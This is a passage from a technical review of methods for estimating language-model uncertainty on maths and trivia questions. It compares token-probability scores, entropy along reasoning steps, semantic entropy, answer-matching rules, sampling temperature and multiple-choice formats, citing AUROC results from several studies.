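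Perplexity, which averages over the tokens, had a lower AUROC than sequence probability in all 18 comparisons that Aichberger and colleagues made. With the same grader, the average drop was 0.006 for short phrases and 0.070 for sentences. They attribute the drop to the average hiding the few informative low-probability tokens among the many with high probabilities. Their sentences are much shorter than GSM8K solutions, for which averaging helped one of the two LM-Polygraph models and hurt the other. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also warns that dividing by length can replace one bias with another.

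Models that reason at length show a pattern consistent with dilution. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that perplexity mostly stayed within the same range whether models usually got a question right or wrong. The hard questions had more outliers with very high perplexity, so the measure could catch some extreme cases.

### Why the final answer looks certain

Scoring only the final answer avoids dilution, but it can miss uncertainty in earlier steps. Suppose a model treats a dozen as ten when solving the problem about Beth's cookies. It writes that four batches of two dozen make 80 cookies and that 80 divided by 16 is 5. When it then writes "The answer is", the token "5" is almost certain to follow, because the model only has to copy it. Any uncertainty would have appeared earlier, where the model wrote 80 instead of 96.

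The distinction is between the probability of an answer $a$ given the question and its probability given the question and one particular chain of reasoning $r$. The first is an average over all the reasoning that the model might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

If 60% of a model's possible solutions lead to 6 and 40% lead to 5, the probability of 6 given the question is about 0.6. But after the model has written any one solution, the final token may have a probability of 0.99, whether it is 6 or 5. That probability doesn't include the uncertainty about which solution the model would write.

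Welch and colleagues call this effect "implicit answer conditioning". In one of their examples, a model that answers questions about images gives a length as 3 inches when the correct answer is 2. The probability it assigns to 3 rises as it settles on that answer in its reasoning, and ends up higher than when it answers without reasoning.

One study compared prompts with and without reasoning for four vision-language models on four sets of image questions. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it made token-probability scores for the final answer worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The decline was larger for a model trained to reason than for one prompted to do so. Agreement between sampled answers remained a reliable measure of confidence and often became more so. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so verbosity doesn't explain the inflated confidence. The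 size of the effect may differ for text questions, because a model can misread an image at the start and then reason consistently from the error.

For text, Yang and colleagues measured the probability of answer tokens on maths and commonsense questions that ask for several answers. When models wrote out their reasoning, the average probability exceeded 0.9 for some of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and it rose further as the model went down its list of answers. In a check with Llama 3 8B, written reasoning raised the probabilities of correct answers, for which more confidence is appropriate. The check doesn't show whether wrong answers gained as much, although the weak ranking by first-token entropy on GSM8K suggests that many did.

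Models often reach an answer long before they state it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five reasoning models for a trial answer after each step on five benchmarks. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that a measure based on token log-probabilities was 3% to 20% higher in the closing answer than in the reasoning before it.

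### Long scientific answers

Both difficulties appear in the benchmark from *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), which contains 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to questions from seven datasets, mostly in science and mathematics. The datasets range from MMLU and SciQ to GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search.

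One experiment measured models' confidence by the probability they gave the answer letter on four multiple-choice sets. Calibration was much worse on GPQA and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K than on MMLU. Most models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one letter, so their confidence hardly varied from question to question. The Mistral models were an exception.

Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral gave almost all the probability to one letter after reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread it more widely, and were often calibrated about as well as the models they were built from, or better. Müller and colleagues observe that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compare several options in their reasoning, while the others settle on one early. They suspect that training explains the difference, but couldn't test this without access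 to the training details.

A further experiment scored whole responses, which averaged from 286 tokens on SVAMP to 2,403 on GPQA. One of the four methods tested, claim-conditioned probability, uses an entailment model to discount synonyms and multiplies the confidences of all the tokens. The products approached zero for both right and wrong answers. Even if every token had a confidence of 0.99, the product would be 0.056 after 286 tokens and about 3 in 100 billion after 2,403. Only one method, agreement between the final answers of ten samples, was well calibrated.

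These results concern calibration, but a badly calibrated score can still rank answers well. Claim-conditioned probability ranked answers best on GSM8K with one of the LM-Polygraph models. Müller and colleagues saw no meaningful relation between this score and correctness in their calibration plots. But such plots group answers by confidence, so they can't show how well the score ranks answers when nearly all its values fall into the lowest group.

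### Scoring only the final answer

How well this repair works depends on the text before the answer. Sequence probability ranked GSM8K answers well in the experiment with Llama 3.2, where reasoning was optional. First-token entropy ranked them less well when Yang and colleagues requested reasoning, especially with the larger Qwen model. That model may copy the result of its reasoning more reliably, which would leave less variation in the final token, but nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

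*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compared how well confidence in different tokens of a response with reasoning correlates with accuracy. The correlation was low for the tokens of the final answer, and it stayed low after adding all earlier occurrences of that answer. With the response split into equal parts, confidence across all tokens in the last part correlated with accuracy much more strongly than confidence across the first part. The last part can include some of the working, where the model still has choices to make, as well as the copied result.

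### Weighting tokens by relevance

Aichberger and colleagues cite several methods that give more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning. In its simplest form, such a score replaces the equal weights in perplexity with weights $w_l$ that add up to 1:

$$U(y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Suppose that only ten tokens in the 120-token solution state the results of steps, and that these ten share all the weight equally. If the doubtful token is one of them, the weighted geometric mean is 0.925, compared with 0.984 when all the tokens count. If the doubt lies in a word such as "divide", which may decide whether the plan is right, the weighted score excludes it. The method therefore depends on identifying the relevant tokens well, which is harder in a calculation than in a sentence that names one fact.

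Of the methods with results on both kinds of task, claim-conditioned probability is the closest to these repairs. It doesn't assign explicit weights, but discounting synonyms serves a similar purpose. In LM-Polygraph, it did worse on GSM8K than on TriviaQA with both models. Müller and colleagues describe two weaknesses that matter more as answers get longer: grammatical words still dilute the signal, and a single mistake by the entailment model can dominate the product.

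### Following uncertainty along the solution

Some methods examine how uncertainty changes from step to step instead of reducing a solution to one average. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) split each solution at blank lines and calculated the mean token entropy of every step. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the average entropy of correct solutions fell towards zero near the end, while that of wrong solutions stayed roughly level, with occasional spikes.

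They then used this pattern to choose one of five solutions to each problem, picking the one with the fewest abrupt jumps in entropy between neighbouring steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the chosen solutions were right 53% of the time, compared with 48% when choosing the lowest mean entropy and 40% for the average solution. With Qwen3 8B, choosing the lowest mean entropy did worse than the average solution (60% against 67%), while choosing the fewest jumps did slightly better (69%). The test had 30 problems, so five percentage points is one or two problems, and these differences are uncertain even after averaging over three runs.

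The advantage also depended on the task. On GPQA, with two of the models, smoothness gave accuracies of 52% and 51%, and the best simple confidence score gave 53% and 51%. Gwak and colleagues also count jumps without dividing by the number of steps. A longer solution has more opportunities for a jump, so the rule may partly be a preference for short solutions.

Length almost entirely explained a related score. DeepConf, a method for choosing among sampled solutions, averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average, to find the weakest stretch of a solution, which an overall average would hide. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which wrote 16 solutions to each of 300 GSM8K problems and 200 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The AUROC here compares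 right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems do not affect it.

| Score | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window confidence | 0.625 | 0.585 |
| Length alone, shorter ranked as better | 0.636 | 0.715 |
| Lowest window confidence after removing the effect of length | 0.520 | 0.486 |

Part of the explanation is that a long solution has more windows, so the confidence of its lowest window tends to be lower by chance. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly remove this effect if confidence varied independently from token to token, but it drifts slowly. When Mallappa extended the scored part of individual MATH-500 solutions from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the score fell by 0.74, compared with only 0.15 after the tokens were shuffled. On GSM8K, three quarters of the solutions were shorter than one window, so their score was their mean confidence.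 The experiment used one small model, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong solutions to compare.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measures uncertainty about the final answer at each step instead of uncertainty about the next token. The model first writes one solution, and the program divides it into steps. After each step, the model continues from that point five times, with some randomness, until it reaches an answer. The program then calculates the entropy of the five answers:

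$$H_k = -\sum_{a} \hat{p}_k(a)\,\log \hat{p}_k(a)$$

Here $\hat{p}_k(a)$ is the share of continuations after step $k$ that end in the answer $a$. If the five continuations give 6, 6, 6, 5 and 8, the entropy is 0.95. If four of them give 6 after the next step, the entropy falls to 0.50, and if all five do, it is zero. The method avoids the copying problem for most of the solution, because a model continuing from an early step still has to work out the remaining steps.

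Zhao calls a solution monotone if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. With Qwen2.5 7B, monotone solutions were right 93.2% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 81.7% for the others. On MATH-500 the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. Accuracy fell further with each additional rise in entropy.

| Rises in entropy | GSM8K solutions | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 solutions | MATH-500 accuracy |
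|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 898 | 93.2% | 135 | 63.7% |
| 1 | 302 | 86.4% | 173 | 43.4% |
| 2 | 83 | 72.3% | 120 | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 36 | 63.9% | 72 | 9.7% |

These counts correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.72 on MATH-500. The ranking is useful but much weaker than ranking by agreement between final answers, which averaged an AUROC of 0.927 on GSM8K with other models.

In a pilot with 300 GSM8K problems, the total fall in entropy from the first step to the last didn't predict correctness. A solution can converge quickly on a wrong answer, which also produces a large fall. The number of times entropy rose between steps did predict correctness. Whether entropy fell monotonically still predicted correctness after adjusting for the number of steps, but the DeepConf score didn't after adjusting for length.

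The gap between monotone and other solutions was 21.9 percentage points in the pilot, but between 5.2 and 13.8 points in three repetitions with different random seeds. The pilot's overall accuracy was only 63%, against about 90% for the same model on the full test set. Chance can't explain such a large difference in accuracy, so the runs must have differed in some other way, and the pilot's figures should be treated with caution.

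The pilot is also the only study that compares how many tokens the methods use. The entropy method took about 1,500 tokens per problem, while writing three complete solutions to check their agreement took 831. On the 73.7% of problems that each method rated most reliable, accuracy was 68.8% with entropy and 70.6% with agreement. Part of that difference came from majority voting, which raised accuracy on all problems from 63% to 66%.

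## Sampling several answers and deciding which are the same

Every method that measures agreement between samples needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones very well on GSM8K when Yang and colleagues compared final numbers, but less well in the LM-Polygraph experiments, which compared whole solutions. Many matching rules come from work on ordinary sentences, which can often be reworded without changing their meaning, whereas changing one digit in a maths answer makes it a different answer.

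### Semantic entropy step by step

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) revise the method that Kuhn and colleagues introduced. They ask a model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1 and once more at 0.1. They grade only the low-temperature answer and use the other ten to measure uncertainty.

The next step is to group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" makes a claim only as a reply to something like "What is the capital of France?" Entailment must hold in both directions because a precise answer entails a vaguer one, as "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the reverse. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, to label each pair of answers as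 entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same three options in a prompt that included the question.

To save comparisons, the program checks each new answer against only one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. This shortcut assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, point out that an entailment model does not guarantee this. Suppose it matches "Olympia, Greece" with both "Olympia" and "Greece", but does not match those two with each other. All three answers form one group if "Olympia, Greece" comes first, but "Greece" gets its own group if "Olympia" comes first.

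Finally, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers $y$ in each group $c$, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculates their entropy:

$$P(c \mid x) \propto \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

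The estimator in the original paper averages $-\log P(c \mid x)$ over the groups without weighting them by probability. For the same groups in this example, it gives a different result, 1.20, because the unlikely answer "London" counts as much as "Paris". Two papers that report "semantic entropy" may therefore have used different formulas.

For services that return only text, Farquhar and colleagues propose a variant, discrete semantic entropy, which replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. If seven of ten answers fall into one group and three into another, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the entropy is 0.61. This variant performed about as well as the original in their tests.

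The number of groups is an even simpler score. When Kuhn and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, its ten samples formed an average of 1.89 groups for questions it answered correctly and 3.89 for those it got wrong. The number of groups had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Four of the five datasets were factual and one, SVAMP, consisted of elementary maths problems, so the average could hide a weakness on maths.

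### Graded similarity

Grouping answers requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair is the same. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues object that this treats "apple" and "granny smith" as being just as different as "apple" and "house". Graded methods instead give each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1.

Lin and colleagues take this similarity either from the share of words that two answers have in common or from the probabilities of an entailment model. They treat the answers as points in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the links, and calculate

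$$U = \sum_{k} \max(0,\; 1 - \lambda_k)$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalized Laplacian, a matrix built from the similarities. If the answers fall into clean groups, with similarity 1 inside each group and 0 between groups, $U$ is the number of groups. Otherwise it can take values in between, such as 1.4. Eccentricity, another of their scores, uses the eigenvectors of the same matrix to place the answers in a space and measures how far they lie from their centre.

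The method of Nikitin and colleagues converts an entailment model's labels into weights of 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and adds the weights from both directions for each pair of answers. It uses these sums to derive a similarity matrix, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, and takes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. When the matrix contains only separate blocks of identical answers, the result equals semantic entropy. The main practical difference is that semantic entropy puts neutral pairs in different groups, just like contradictions, while this method treats them as partly alike.

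### Five answers to a maths problem

Suppose a problem asks how many dollars someone earns, and five samples give "18", "$18.00", "18 dollars", "eighteen" and "16". The table shows the count-based semantic entropy in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) under four rules for deciding which answers are the same.

| Rule | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grouping | 4 and 1 | 0.50 |
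| Exact string matching | 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.61 |
| String matching after removing currency signs, units and ".00" | 3, 1 and 1 | 0.95 |
| A similarity model that treats all five as the same | 5 | 0 |

Exact matching gives this question the highest uncertainty score possible with five samples, as if the model had given five different numbers. The similarity model that merges everything gives it the lowest score, as if all five samples had agreed.

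The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a wrong entropy does not necessarily lower it. It falls when questions with different amounts of real disagreement get the same score. Exact matching produces these ties when the model varies its format, but it gives the correct entropy when every sample is a bare number, such as 0.50 for "18, 18, 18, 18, 16". A similarity model that merges all numbers gives every question a score of zero, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

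Graded scores have the same weakness. Suppose a similarity model correctly rates the four versions of 18 as identical but gives each of them a similarity of 0.9 to "16". The eigenvalue score is then 1.03 instead of 2, and the entropy of the eigenvalues, calculated directly from these similarities, is 0.14 instead of 0.50. Both scores still reflect the disagreement, but so weakly that minor differences in wording on other questions can produce higher scores.

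Semantic entropy is a score for the question, so with correct grouping it is 0.50 whether the experimenter grades "18" or "16". Lin and colleagues therefore also calculated a confidence for each answer, and found that it predicted more reliably whether that answer was correct. One simple version is the share of samples in the answer's group, which is 0.8 for "18" and 0.2 for "16".

### Names and their aliases

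With names, the usual difficulty is recognizing answers that match. Five samples might give "JFK", "John F. Kennedy", "President Kennedy", "John Kennedy" and "Lyndon Johnson". Exact matching again gives 1.61, although four of the samples name the same person. Simple text clean-up cannot turn "JFK" into "John F. Kennedy", so the program needs some knowledge of language or of the world. An entailment model that is given the question can often supply this knowledge. A pair such as "Cat Stevens" and "Yusuf Islam" is harder, because nothing in the wording shows that they are the same singer.

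TriviaQA's alias lists cover only the correct answer, so they help with grading but don't show whether two wrong answers name the same person. A system that answers new questions has no such list.

Word overlap can be a misleading measure of similarity when answers contain numbers. "She earns 18 dollars a day" and "She earns 16 dollars a day" share five of the seven different words they contain, an overlap of 0.71, while "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" have an overlap of zero. A method that relied on this measure would therefore rate the contradictory amounts as more similar than the two names for Kennedy. An entailment model should do better, but it still has to give one digit more weight than the rest of the sentence.

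Answers can also differ in precision. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The two-way test put them in separate groups, so the method predicted an error, although the year and the full date were consistent. In maths, whether "18.33" and "55/3" should count as the same answer depends on how much rounding the problem allows.

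Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against human labels for 300 answers. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. Neither figure measures how well the model compares numbers in maths answers.

### A large drop on GSM8K

*Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) compared agreement methods on TriviaQA and GSM8K with five models while testing a trained scorer called LARS. The researchers drew five samples per question and used GPT-3.5 to grade the answers. With every model, the number of groups and eccentricity both had a much lower AUROC on GSM8K than on TriviaQA.

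| Model | Number of groups, TriviaQA | Number of groups, GSM8K | Eccentricity, TriviaQA | Eccentricity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.819 | 0.584 | 0.853 | 0.664 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.792 | 0.513 | 0.812 | 0.547 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.813 | 0.600 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.757 | 0.532 | 0.818 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.744 | 0.566 | 0.764 | 0.595 |

Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the drop to the sentence-similarity model, which they say may perform worse when numerical values matter most. Their results allow a fairly direct check, because they also report an entropy that uses the same length-normalized probabilities without grouping the answers. Grouping raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on the model, but on GSM8K the change ranged only from a loss of 0.01 to a gain of 0.02.

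The similarity model is unlikely to account for the whole drop. With Llama 3 8B, the average token probability of a single answer, which involves no comparison between answers, also did worse on GSM8K (0.686 against 0.748). P(True) fell less, from 0.842 to 0.797, and ranked GSM8K answers far better than any of the agreement methods did. The agreement scores therefore left out much of the information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

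Yaldiz and colleagues prompted for "precise, short, one sentence answers" on both datasets and describe no step that extracts the final number. The similarity model therefore seems to have compared whole short responses rather than long worked solutions or bare numbers. Asking for one sentence also leaves little room for reasoning, and a model that guesses at most problems will produce scattered samples under any comparison rule. Repeating the test with extracted numbers would separate the effect of the comparison rule from the effect of guessing, but they did not do this.

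Entailment can work on maths. In Xia and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, agreement by entailment and semantic entropy were the best methods on GSM8K. Their prompt included examples with written reasoning, and they drew 20 samples, four times as many as Yaldiz and colleagues. Either difference could have helped, so the results are a reason to be cautious about using similarity models on numbers, but not to rule them out.

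### Comparing only the final answers

For maths, the strongest results for agreement come from comparing final answers. Yang and colleagues got their high AUROC on GSM8K with exact matching, and when Müller and colleagues tested methods on long responses, agreement between final answers was the only well-calibrated one.

The first step is to extract the final answer from the response. The prompt can tell the model to end with a fixed phrase or put the result in a box, so that a program can find it. If the model doesn't follow the instruction, the program may take the last number in the text. This usually works, but a solution that ends "so she earns $18 on each of the 7 days" gives 7 instead of 18. A response cut off at its length limit gives an intermediate result, and a program that treats commas as separators reads "1,000" as two numbers.

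Failed extractions can distort the agreement score in either direction. If the program records each failure as a blank, the blanks match, and a question the model never finished answering looks like one it was certain about. If the program counts each failure as a different answer, the same question looks highly uncertain. Discarding the failures avoids both problems but leaves fewer samples.

After extraction, the program must put the answers into a common form. For most GSM8K problems, removing currency signs, commas, units and trailing zeros is enough. But removing units makes "18 dollars" and "18 cents" the same answer, while "90 minutes" and "1.5 hours" remain different.

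Harder problems often have answers such as fractions, roots or formulas, which a program can test for symbolic equivalence. It converts both answers into algebraic expressions, subtracts one from the other, and tries to simplify the difference to zero. This matches $(x+1)^2$ with $x^2+2x+1$, and $1/\sqrt{2}$ with $\sqrt{2}/2$, while string matching would count each pair as two different answers.

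Symbolic checking can go wrong when the program converts an answer's text into an expression. It may read "2 1/2" as 2 times 1/2, and it cannot tell from the text alone whether "(0, 1)" is a point or an interval. Simplification sometimes misses a true match between complicated expressions, because no procedure can decide equality for every expression built from the usual functions. The program may also simplify $x/x$ to 1, although $x/x$ is undefined at $x = 0$. Checking the expressions numerically at several points catches many missed matches, but the experimenter has to choose how close two values must be to count as equal.

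Despite these failures, a final number is easier to compare than a name or a sentence, because a few fixed rules cover most cases. The approach depends on the task having one short final answer, so it helps little with proofs or explanations, where the reasoning is the answer.

### Short word problems

Semantic entropy has had mixed results on SVAMP. In the most recent test, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher AUROC on SVAMP than on TriviaQA for three of four models. Nikitin and colleagues found a lower AUROC on SVAMP for the two large models whose results they give in full. Both experiments drew ten samples at a temperature of 1.

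| Experiment | Model | TriviaQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raveendran and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.787 | 0.841 |
| Raveendran and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| Raveendran and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 0.767 | 0.890 |
| Raveendran and colleagues | Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.791 | 0.698 |
| Nikitin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Nikitin and colleagues | Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.66 |

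The answer format probably explains much of the success in the first three rows. Raveendran and colleagues told the models to answer as briefly as possible and included five solved examples, so a typical maths answer should be little more than a number. For the same three models, entropy without grouping scored between 0.835 and 0.858 on SVAMP, compared with 0.744 to 0.758 on TriviaQA. Most of the advantage on maths was therefore present before the entailment model compared answers. These results show that semantic entropy can work well on short maths answers, but they provide little evidence about whether entailment models handle numbers well.

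Falcon 7B Instruct probably did worse because it could solve few of the problems. When the experimenters rejected its most uncertain SVAMP answers step by step, the average accuracy of the remaining answers was only 0.28. Agreement by entailment may have ranked SimpleQA answers poorly for the same reason.

This explanation fits Llama 2 70B Chat less well, since the corresponding average was 0.61. For this model, grouping raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only from 0.59 to 0.62 on SVAMP, similar to what Yaldiz and colleagues found on GSM8K. With Falcon 40B Instruct, however, grouping raised it by 0.11 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on SVAMP.

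Nikitin and colleagues' graded method recovered much of the loss. With Llama 2 70B Chat, it scored 0.76 on SVAMP, compared with 0.62 for semantic entropy, and 0.84 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.77. They argue that models often give answers that are similar but not strictly equivalent, and that semantic entropy wrongly puts these in separate groups. For instance, one answer to a word problem might include a step that another leaves out. The fuller answer entails the shorter one but not vice versa, so the two-way test separates them even though both reach the same number.

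When Raveendran and colleagues tested the same graded method on brief answers, it scored almost the same as semantic entropy on SVAMP, within about 0.01 for all four models. This would be expected if the method helps mainly by tolerating differences in how much information answers contain, though the two experiments also used different models.

Raveendran and colleagues replace the entailment model with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and group answers by the distance between their embeddings. On TriviaQA, their method scored slightly higher than semantic entropy with all four models, and on SVAMP it scored slightly lower with three of them. All the differences were below 0.02 and within the reported uncertainty, so they are at most weak evidence that embeddings work better for names than for numbers. The method also needs graded answers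 to tune its distance thresholds separately for each model and dataset.

### Sampling temperature

How much the samples vary depends on the temperature as well as on how well the model can answer the question. At a temperature near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so even a doubtful answer appears certain. At a high temperature, random sampling makes the answers differ even on questions that the model can usually answer. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 best balanced these two problems on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and reported that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

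In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found much greater sensitivity to temperature. They drew five sentence-length answers to each question and used a language model to judge which were equivalent. With Falcon 40B, semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SVAMP. The best temperature also depended on the model, and was 1.0 for Falcon 7B Instruct on TriviaQA.

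The value may be lower on SVAMP because a single random token can change the result at several points in a calculation, while a model recalling a name it knows has fewer chances to go wrong. Cecere and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they observed the difference in only one model.

They compared four ways of choosing the temperature. The first uses the test answers, which a real system would not have, to pick the best fixed temperature for each model and dataset. The second uses the temperature that worked best on average for other models and datasets. The third picks a fixed temperature at random, with the results averaged over 100 draws. The fourth is their own method, Monte Carlo Temperature, which draws one sample at each of five temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, so no single temperature has to be chosen. The AUROC of semantic entropy with each method was as follows:

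| Model | Temperature | TriviaQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | Best for each dataset | 0.845 | 0.768 |
| Falcon 40B | Best on other models and datasets | 0.810 | 0.654 |
| Falcon 40B | Fixed value picked at random | 0.774 | 0.689 |
| Falcon 40B | Five different temperatures | 0.809 | 0.781 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Best for each dataset | 0.824 | 0.813 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Best on other models and datasets | 0.735 | 0.755 |
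| Mistral 7B Instruct | Fixed value picked at random | 0.728 | 0.740 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Five different temperatures | 0.754 | 0.762 |

With Falcon 40B, the gap between TriviaQA and SVAMP was 0.16 at the temperature borrowed from other tests but 0.03 with five different temperatures. With Mistral, the choice of temperature reversed the order of the two datasets. A comparison between trivia and maths at a single temperature can therefore reflect how well that temperature suits each dataset. But temperature does not explain every difference. Even at the best temperature for each dataset, Falcon 7B Instruct did much worse on SVAMP (0.663) than on TriviaQA (0.807), which is consistent with its result in the experiment by Raveendran and colleagues.

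When a model writes out its reasoning, each sample may involve many random choices before the final answer. In the pilot with 300 GSM8K problems, Zhao varied the temperature of the continuations used to track uncertainty along a solution. The accuracy gap between solutions with steadily falling entropy and the rest was about 23 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0. Zhao concludes that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise. The gap was indeed smallest at the highest temperature, but it was largest at the lowest and showed no clear trend in between. It also varied by more than eight points between repetitions that differed only in their random seeds, so the pilot does not identify a best temperature for maths.

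## Multiple-choice questions

When a model answers with a letter, a program can group its answers without an entailment model or algebra, because two answers match only if they are the same letter. The answer is also a single token, so the probabilities at that position cover every answer the model could give. If the model assigns 0.7 to B and 0.1 to each of A, C and D, a program can read the model's uncertainty from those four numbers.

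The entropy over the option letters can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is 1.39 nats for four options and 2.30 for ten. In the example, the entropy is 0.94 nats. Entropy over the full vocabulary can be higher because the model may give some probability to tokens that aren't option letters, such as "The". If a dataset mixes four-option and ten-option questions, the ten-option ones can have higher entropy even if the model is no more likely to get them wrong.

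If the model writes only a letter, the program can read the probability of each letter directly. Sampling at a temperature of 1 draws from the same distribution, but takes more compute and adds noise. Ten samples from the example above would contain seven Bs on average, but often six or eight. With single-letter answers, semantic entropy depends only on the letter counts, so its ability to recognize paraphrases does not help. This may be why sequence probability beat semantic entropy so clearly on MMLU in one of the LM-Polygraph experiments.

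Sampling becomes useful again when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The letter's probability then depends on the one chain of reasoning the model happened to write, while each new sample contains new reasoning.

### The same questions with and without options

The most direct test of the format is to ask the same questions with and without answer options. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) did this with four models that answer questions about sound recordings. The study removed the options from four sets of questions, dropped the questions that made no sense without them, and used another model to compare the free answers with the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 57.6% with options to 36.6% without them.

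With answer options, first-token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.714 for semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. Without options, semantic entropy did slightly better, at 0.697 compared with 0.679. The highest entropy of any token in the response nearly matched it at 0.694, without the compute needed to sample ten answers. First-token entropy therefore seems to have done worse without options mainly because the first token of a free answer is often not the one that determines the answer. Text-only models may behave differently.

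*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that take images and text. On the multiple-choice set ScienceQA, a score based on the most uncertain token had an AUROC of 0.79, the same as semantic entropy, with less than a fifth of the compute. On MM-Vet, which asks for short free-form answers, the token score's AUROC was only 0.64. The two sets contain different questions, so the drop may not come from the format alone.

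A list of options also makes new methods possible. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested scores that use only a model's text output, and asked for written reasoning throughout. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.696 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.710 with a 30-billion-parameter one. T3, which has the model write an explanation for every option and then compare them, had about 0.85 with both. Asking the model for its two best answers with a confidence for each, and combining five such reports, gave 0.825 and 0.868. Both of these methods make the model consider alternatives to its first choice, while semantic entropy uses repeated sampling, which brings up an alternative only if the model chooses it in one of the samples.

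### How lucky guesses lower the AUROC

A model that guesses the answer to an open-ended trivia question is rarely right, but a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. An uncertainty score cannot separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones if the model was equally unsure in both cases.

Lucky guesses can keep a score that detects knowledge perfectly from reaching an AUROC of 1. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 80 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. The score gives every known answer a low value and every guess the same high value. Pairing each of the 30 wrong answers with each of the 50 right ones makes 1,500 pairs. The 1,200 pairs that contain a known answer are in the correct order, while the 300 that contain a lucky guess are ties and count as half. The AUROC is 1,350 divided by 1,500, or 0.90.

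If the model knows a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest among $m$ options, the highest possible AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-k)/m}{k + (1-k)/m}$$

The second fraction is the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses. The ceiling falls when the model can answer fewer questions without guessing, and when the questions have fewer options.

| Share of questions known | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
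|---|---|---|---|
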